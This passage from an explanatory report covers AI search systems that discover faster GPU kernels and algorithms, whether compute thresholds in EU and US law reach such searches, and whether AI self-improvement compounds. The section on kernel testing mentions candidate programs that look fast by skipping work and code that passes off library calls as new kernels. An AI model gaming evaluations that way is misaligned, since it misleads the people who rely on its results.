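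One competition was for TriMul, an operation in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The table gives running times in microseconds, so lower is better. Independent sampling again used the same model and number of replies.

| GPU | Best human entry | Independent sampling | TTT-Discover | Time saved against best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,531.5 | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 | 51% |
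| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371.1 | 5,390.3 | 1,161.2 | 15% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,038.9 | 3,254.9 | 914.2 | 12% |
| AMD MI300X | 2,515.8 | 4,902.0 | 1,555.7 | 38% |

An open-weight model beat every human entrant on four kinds of GPU, even though the search timed its candidates only on the H100. The winning kernels combine many small steps so the chip moves data to and from memory less often. They leave the largest multiplications to libraries the chip makers had already optimized.

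The search method made a big difference. In separate H100 tests, the full system's kernel ran in 1,203 microseconds. When the system built on earlier programs but had no training, its kernel took 2,061 microseconds, which would have placed second among the human entries. With training but without building on earlier programs, the kernel took 5,274 microseconds. These were single runs, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that an ordinary evolutionary search with this model can write a good kernel, and that test-time training may be what makes it the best one.

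The other competition was for an operation that DeepSeek's models use when they generate text. On AMD's MI300X, TTT-Discover's kernels took 1,669 to 1,706 microseconds, depending on the machine, compared with 1,654 to 1,689 for the best human entry. The kernels were never significantly faster than that entry, and they relied mostly on settings for PyTorch's automatic compiler rather than detailed new code.

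Limited access to hardware may have contributed to this weaker result. The researchers couldn't rent enough AMD MI300X GPUs, so they timed candidates on NVIDIA's H200 and hoped the results would carry over. A company with its own AMD machines wouldn't have had this problem.

The $500 also may not cover the timing tests, which ran on a separate cloud service. If each of 25,600 candidates occupied an H100 for 30 seconds, the tests would take 213 hours and cost about $640 at $3 an hour. The whole search would then cost less than $1,200.

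The same model did well on a problem closer to job scheduling. In a past AtCoder programming contest, entrants had to plan a series of factory upgrades to maximize total production. TTT-Discover started from scratch and scored 848.41 million, ahead of the best human's 847.67 million. It also beat a Sakana AI system that used Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and scored 848.37 million. Independent sampling with gpt-oss-120b scored 772.43 million.

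### How the kernels passed their tests

A kernel search needs a strict evaluator because a program can look fast by skipping part of the work. TTT-Discover's evaluator used the competition's own testing code, which compares each kernel's output with that of a trusted PyTorch program before timing it. A kernel that failed this check scored zero.

The researchers then submitted their TriMul kernels for the A100 and H100 to the official leaderboard. A server fault kept them from submitting the B200 and MI300X kernels, so they timed those kernels ten times on the same kind of testing system, and the organizers verified the results.

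The organizers also read the TriMul code and concluded that it followed much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. They warned that it stores some intermediate values at lower precision. The competition's rules allow this, but it could cause numerical errors in a full application. A company would need to test the kernel inside its own model before using it.

Other developers have trained models to write kernels in general before giving them a particular problem. Cognition's Kevin and Tsinghua University's AutoTriton both use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, accepts that such systems can write competitive kernels for isolated benchmark problems. But it argues that most benchmarks use standard operations with fixed sizes, while real services must handle changing sizes and unusual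 operations.

### What NVIDIA gained from a week of search

NVIDIA makes the B200, so it might seem to have a large advantage in writing kernels for that chip. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long search at NVIDIA for faster attention kernels. An agent ran the search. It could read documentation, study earlier versions, run tests and fix its own errors, and a second mechanism redirected it when it got stuck.

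The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The best kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source version. Experts had spent months optimizing both, which helps explain why the gains are smaller than TTT-Discover's on TriMul.

One of the improvements shows what profiling tools add. (A profiler is a program that measures where another program spends its time.) A B200 kernel divides its work among groups of threads, which share a fixed number of registers, the chip's fastest storage. The agent's kernel had copied FlashAttention-4's allocation, and the profiler showed that one group was running out of registers while another had some to spare. The agent moved a few:

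| Group | Units in group | Registers per unit before | Registers per unit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating attention weights | 8 | 192 | 184 |
| Correcting running totals | 4 | 80 | 88 |
| Other tasks | 4 | 48 | 56 |

Both allocations use the full budget of 2,048, since

8 × 192 + 4 × 80 + 4 × 48 = 8 × 184 + 4 × 88 + 4 × 56 = 2,048.

This change made the kernel 2.1% faster on one of the two types of attention tested and had no measurable effect on the other. An evaluator that returned only total running time would not have shown where the problem was.

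Chen, Ye and colleagues gave a kernel no credit for speed if its output was wrong. To check whether the agent had tuned the kernel too closely to its tests, they tried it on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and attention type, most of which the search had not used. It beat cuDNN on 68 of them and FlashAttention-4 on 74.

Much of what NVIDIA used is available to outsiders. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, and its reference material included programming guides and FlashAttention-4's public code. Renting one B200 for a week would cost about $840 at $5 an hour, though the researchers don't say how many GPUs the main search used or what the model calls cost. But the agent was internal to NVIDIA, and the company's kernel specialists gave feedback on the work.

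The mechanism that redirected the agent mattered more than the reference material. In 24-hour tests on two other kernels, the agent's code was 88% and 48% slower without the redirection, compared with 2% and 14% slower without the reference material. An outside group could build a similar mechanism without NVIDIA's private knowledge.

Chen, Ye and colleagues also compared their agent with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and K-Search on three tasks. Each search had about 11 hours on one H100. The agent's kernels were 22–39% faster than those of K-Search, the strongest of the other three systems. But on one task, the agent's kernels beat the expert-written reference in only 10.5% of test cases, so a strong model and a good agent don't guarantee a better kernel than an expert's within half a day.

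More computation helped only moderately. The best kernels from eight searches that shared their results every four hours took 4–13% less time to run than the best from eight separate searches with the same total budget of up to 256 GPU-hours. NVIDIA doesn't report using any of these kernels in its products.

### What Meta's private resources added

Meta has gone further and put evolved kernels into production. Its system, KernelEvolve, searches through hundreds of versions of a kernel. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, reports that an advertising model called Andromeda now handles over 60% more requests in the same time on NVIDIA GPUs. On Meta's own MTIA chips, another advertising model now trains more than 25% faster.

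If a model handles 60% more requests, the same traffic needs 37.5% fewer machines (1 − 1/1.6). Training that is 25% faster takes 20% less time. Meta doesn't say what share of its computing these two models use, so the company-wide saving is unknown.

Meta's private resources helped in ways that an outside group would find hard to copy, most clearly with its MTIA chips. Public language models were trained on almost no MTIA code, and without help they write ordinary GPU code that fails on MTIA. Meta solved this by giving the model internal manuals and code examples during the search. A better public model would still need those manuals.

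Meta also has many more chips for testing. One server can run hundreds of agents but holds only 8 GPUs or 24 MTIA chips. An agent with its own chip would occupy it for 8 to 12 minutes per candidate, mostly while the model was still writing. KernelEvolve instead sends finished candidates to a shared pool of hundreds of chips. A small group could do the same with fewer chips, but its searches would take longer.

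Traffic data tells Meta which kernels are worth improving and for which sizes of input. One evolved kernel performs convolution, which combines each item in a sequence with its neighbors. *KernelEvolve* compares it with the faster of two PyTorch methods on an H100:

| Sequences × channels × length | PyTorch | Evolved kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 96 × 200 | 0.241 ms | 0.149 ms | 1.62 times |
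| 32 × 256 × 1,024 | 0.055 ms | 0.060 ms | 0.91 times |
| 64 × 768 × 1,024 | 0.554 ms | 1.128 ms | 0.49 times |

The same kernel is much faster on one size and takes twice as long on another. Someone who didn't know which sizes a service used could easily optimize for the wrong ones. Any operator can record the sizes its own service uses, but outsiders can't see Meta's.

Some kernels are valuable to Meta even if they perform little computation. Its advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if the chip lacks a kernel for just one of them, the preparation may have to run on separate servers. In one example, this raised the delay for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the service's limit of 100. An outsider with the chip and its manuals could write the missing kernel, but only Meta would benefit.

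Meta checks each kernel's output against a PyTorch version, within a tolerance that depends on the precision. It also prohibits cheating, such as calling an existing library and presenting the result as a new kernel. KernelEvolve passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing, and produced correct versions of 160 standard operations on each of three types of chip.

### Has an open-weight search improved a large fleet?

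None of these studies shows that a search with an open-weight model has improved a large production fleet. TTT-Discover's evidence comes from competitions, and the Berkeley researchers and NVIDIA used closed models. Klarna applied its result to a large pipeline, but its search used Gemini, which is also closed.

Meta comes closest. KernelEvolve can use Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or Meta's own models, including Llama, whose parameters Meta has released. Meta also uses records of past searches to train smaller models it can run on its own machines. But it doesn't say which models wrote the kernels behind the 60% and 25% gains, so those gains can't be credited to open-weight models.

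This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that open-weight models are too weak for the work. Companies have little reason to publish every optimization, and few organizations have both a large fleet and a reason to avoid closed models. TTT-Discover's kernels beat human experts in a well-tested competition, and anyone with a fleet could easily afford its $500 search.

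## Would limits on large developers stop this kind of discovery?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York single out the developers of the most powerful AI models. They set thresholds for the computing used to train a model and, in the two states, also for the developer's revenue. An evolutionary coding agent mostly runs a model that someone has already trained, so a search can produce a valuable optimization without coming near any of these thresholds.

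### What the laws measure

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact.

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets the threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act has used the same threshold and revenue figure since the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) revised it.

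| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Developer's annual revenue | Not part of the test | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | More than $500 million for the heavier duties |

None of the three laws sets a maximum. In California, a developer above both thresholds has to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. That summary could in principle cover an internal search with a frontier model. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a search for a better scheduling rule is very unlikely to pose a risk that large.

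Legislators deliberately exempted smaller developers. California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis. The New York law also excludes companies that only use other developers' models, even if they build products on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Klarna would therefore not become a frontier developer by running its three-week search with AlphaEvolve, whatever its revenue.

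### Does a search count as training?

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch do not change the model's parameters, so the compute used in their searches does not count toward the total.

The EU's definition is broader. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* includes activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as generating artificial training data. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, except where it contributes "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the law.

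AlphaEvolve's search for a faster way to train Gemini closely resembles that example. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the search would count, because a program made the discovery and engineers could have used the result without learning much from it. Even if the Commission did count it, the search would add very little to the total for a large model.

Test-time training does change the model. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations under EU rules only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training Qwen3-8B took an estimated 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so its threshold is about 5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, test-time training on one problem took about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so a group could run it about 19,000 times before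 reaching the threshold.

The thresholds also miss the improvement that AlphaEvolve made to Gemini's training. The Commission's guidelines give this formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they run, *H* is each chip's maximum speed and *U* is the fraction of that speed they achieve. Suppose a run takes 100 days at 40% of maximum speed. A faster kernel that shortens it to 99 days does the same operations in less time, so *U* rises to 40.4% and *C* stays the same. The developer gets the same model a day sooner, or can use the extra day to train for 1% longer.

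### How far below the thresholds is a search?

The same formula gives an upper limit for one FunSearch run, using the hardware in Romera-Paredes and colleagues' estimate. Fifteen A100s, each with a maximum speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would run for 48 hours. At full speed, that comes to

15 × (48 × 3,600) × (3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

The table compares this with two larger totals. The second row assumes that each of the 140 cap-set runs took as much computing as the run above. The last row is a deliberately extreme case in which each of 5,000 candidates runs on an H100 at full speed for 100 hours.

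| Search | Operations | Compared with 10<sup>25</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FunSearch run | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 12,000 times lower | 120,000 times lower |
| All 140 cap-set runs | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 90 times lower | 900 times lower |
| 5,000 candidates, 100 hours each | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 times lower | 56 times lower |

Even a law that counted searches would miss nearly all of them if it kept the present thresholds. To cover a single FunSearch run, a regulator would have to set the threshold so low that it also covered a lot of ordinary university research.

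### The case that useful discoveries are cheap

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing earlier advances took. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The study lists 36 innovations that Meta used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

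| Innovation | Operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, the most computing-intensive on the list | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Unknown |

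By these estimates, the experiments in the transformer paper took about a twentieth as much computing as one FunSearch run. Seventeen of the 36 innovations needed no more computing than that run, and even the most demanding one took only 1/260 of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict cap on computing. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures.

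A cap's effect depends on whether it limits operations or hardware. Nine innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a whole model. But several of these methods coordinate many chips, so a limit on hardware would have blocked them. AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic also leaves the mathematics unchanged, but engineers can time a kernel without thousands of chips, so the heuristic would be harder to block with either type of cap.

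A strict enough limit could still slow a search a lot. One of Barnett's examples, far stricter than any current law, is a budget of 10<sup>21</sup> operations a month, which is enough for one FunSearch run. Since 4 of 140 runs found the 512-member cap set, a group would need 35 runs, or almost three years, for each success on average.

Barnett's figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and work that companies such as Google and OpenAI kept private. The true amounts were therefore higher, although researchers under a cap would probably have used their computing more carefully. Among innovations that used more than negligible computing, the number of operations also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a cap would then stop more innovations.

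### The case that the gains go to large developers

A discovery made with few resources may still be of little use to a small developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested whether improvements in training help equally at every scale. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text.

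They express an improvement as a function *f(C)*. If the old method needs *C* operations to reach a certain performance, the new one needs *C/f(C)*. With *f(C)* = 10, for example, a result that used to take 10<sup>20</sup> operations would take 10<sup>19</sup>. For some improvements *f* is constant, and for others it grows with *C*.

Most of the improvements they tested were of the constant kind and fairly small. The largest exception was the change from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. At a small scale, all the tested improvements together, including the transformer, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 8. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which they use as the level of computing for 2023:

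| Change | Reduction in computing at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms. The first two changes depend on scale, and their share of the total is

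log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most computing have benefited most from better algorithms. Limits on computing might therefore slow progress, because developers would gain less from known improvements and would find it harder to recognize new ones whose advantage is small at first.

The 352 figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the measured trend would change the figure considerably. The total is also lower than an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the same period, perhaps because the study leaves out some improvements in data and other areas.

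These results are compatible with Barnett's, because Barnett estimates how much computing it takes to develop an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much the innovation helps. By these estimates, the transformer took among the least computing to develop and helped the most. A few researchers with eight graphics chips could develop it, but only developers with far more computing could get the full benefit.

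### Where AlphaEvolve fits

Neither study uses AlphaEvolve as evidence, and its results at Google don't fit either one well. Gundlach and colleagues count operations, so they leave out improvements such as FlashAttention that save time without reducing the number of operations. The tiling heuristic is this kind of improvement, so it would have no effect on their measure.

Large developers gain more from AlphaEvolve's optimizations only because they apply them to more computing. The percentage saved shows no sign of growing with scale, unlike the transformer's advantage. If a law cut Gemini's training to a tenth of its size, the heuristic might still save 1%, but the total saving would be a tenth as large. The scheduling rule would keep saving 0.7% on the rest of Google's computing. Such a law would make some discoveries less valuable to Google without making them harder to find.

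Limits on computing would matter more for ideas that researchers can judge only by training large models. Suppose a search tested each of 5,000 candidates with a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The total would be

5,000 × 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> = 6.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

By comparison, ShinkaEvolve's 30 tests of a formula for mixture-of-experts models took about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Only a very large developer could run the bigger search, and a cap on total computing could stop it. The present thresholds would not stop it, because they apply to each model separately and each test model would be far below them.

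A cap on large training runs would also hold back small groups whose problems need better open-weight models, but not those that can manage with the models already released.

Better algorithms also gradually weaken any fixed threshold. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, which would put it outside California's definition. California anticipated this problem when it found that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and from 2027 a state department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

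In the EU, Article 51 already requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, for reasons that include algorithmic improvements. But there is also pressure to raise the threshold, because developers are using more computing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

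### Do the savings build on one another?

Limits on large developers would be more urgent if AlphaEvolve had started a self-reinforcing process. Google used AlphaEvolve, which is based on Gemini, to speed up Gemini's training. In principle, the next Gemini could find a larger speedup, which would help produce an even better successor.

A 1% cut in training time doesn't do this by itself. It is a single saving, which shortens a 100-day run by one day. If Google found ten such cuts in succession, the total would be

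1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

Whether the process speeds up depends on how each saving compares with the one before. The table starts with a 1% cut and shows the total reduction in training time under four assumptions:

| Each new saving | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large as the last | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% smaller than the last | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| The same size | 9.6% | 18% |
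| 10% larger than the last | 15% | 44% |

Each step of progress makes the next one bigger only in the last case. That is hard to sustain by improving a single kernel, since the one AlphaEvolve improved took only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Further savings have to come from other parts of training, where engineers may already have made the easy improvements.

Google has not published a series of cuts to Gemini's training time. The four further uses of AlphaEvolve that it reported in May 2026 don't include another cut, although better chips could shorten training later. In the compiler experiments by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro did build on a heuristic from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the final gain was only 0.61%.

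The 1% is also small compared with the usual pace of progress. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by 1% in a little over three days. At Gundlach and colleagues' slower estimate of 2.1 times a year, a 1% fall takes about five days.

AlphaEvolve is one of many ways AI contributes to AI research, so the total effect could be much larger. Google DeepMind looked for such an effect in its own work and reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

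Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes in September, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, with fewer than three rounds of human instructions. In the rest, people still set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. By that definition, AlphaEvolve's 1% improvement is also self-improvement, even if it leads to no further improvements.

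Both statements could be true. AI may do a large share of the work while overall progress follows its previous trend, for example because each advance takes more effort than the last. The lab's situation may also have changed between the two statements. Neither statement shows that AlphaEvolve's savings are growing.

Limited compute could slow AI self-improvement even if AI became much better at inventing algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the amount of training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available compute, and further improvement requires more chips. If reality is closer to the alternative, a limit on training compute would also limit self-improvement, although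 it would not prevent the discoveries themselves.

Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested on November 30 that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model for research on its successor. This rule would target this kind of discovery more directly than the present thresholds, which don't restrict how a developer uses a model. But it would probably have little effect on optimizations like AlphaEvolve's, because a developer could keep searching with its previous model during the wait.
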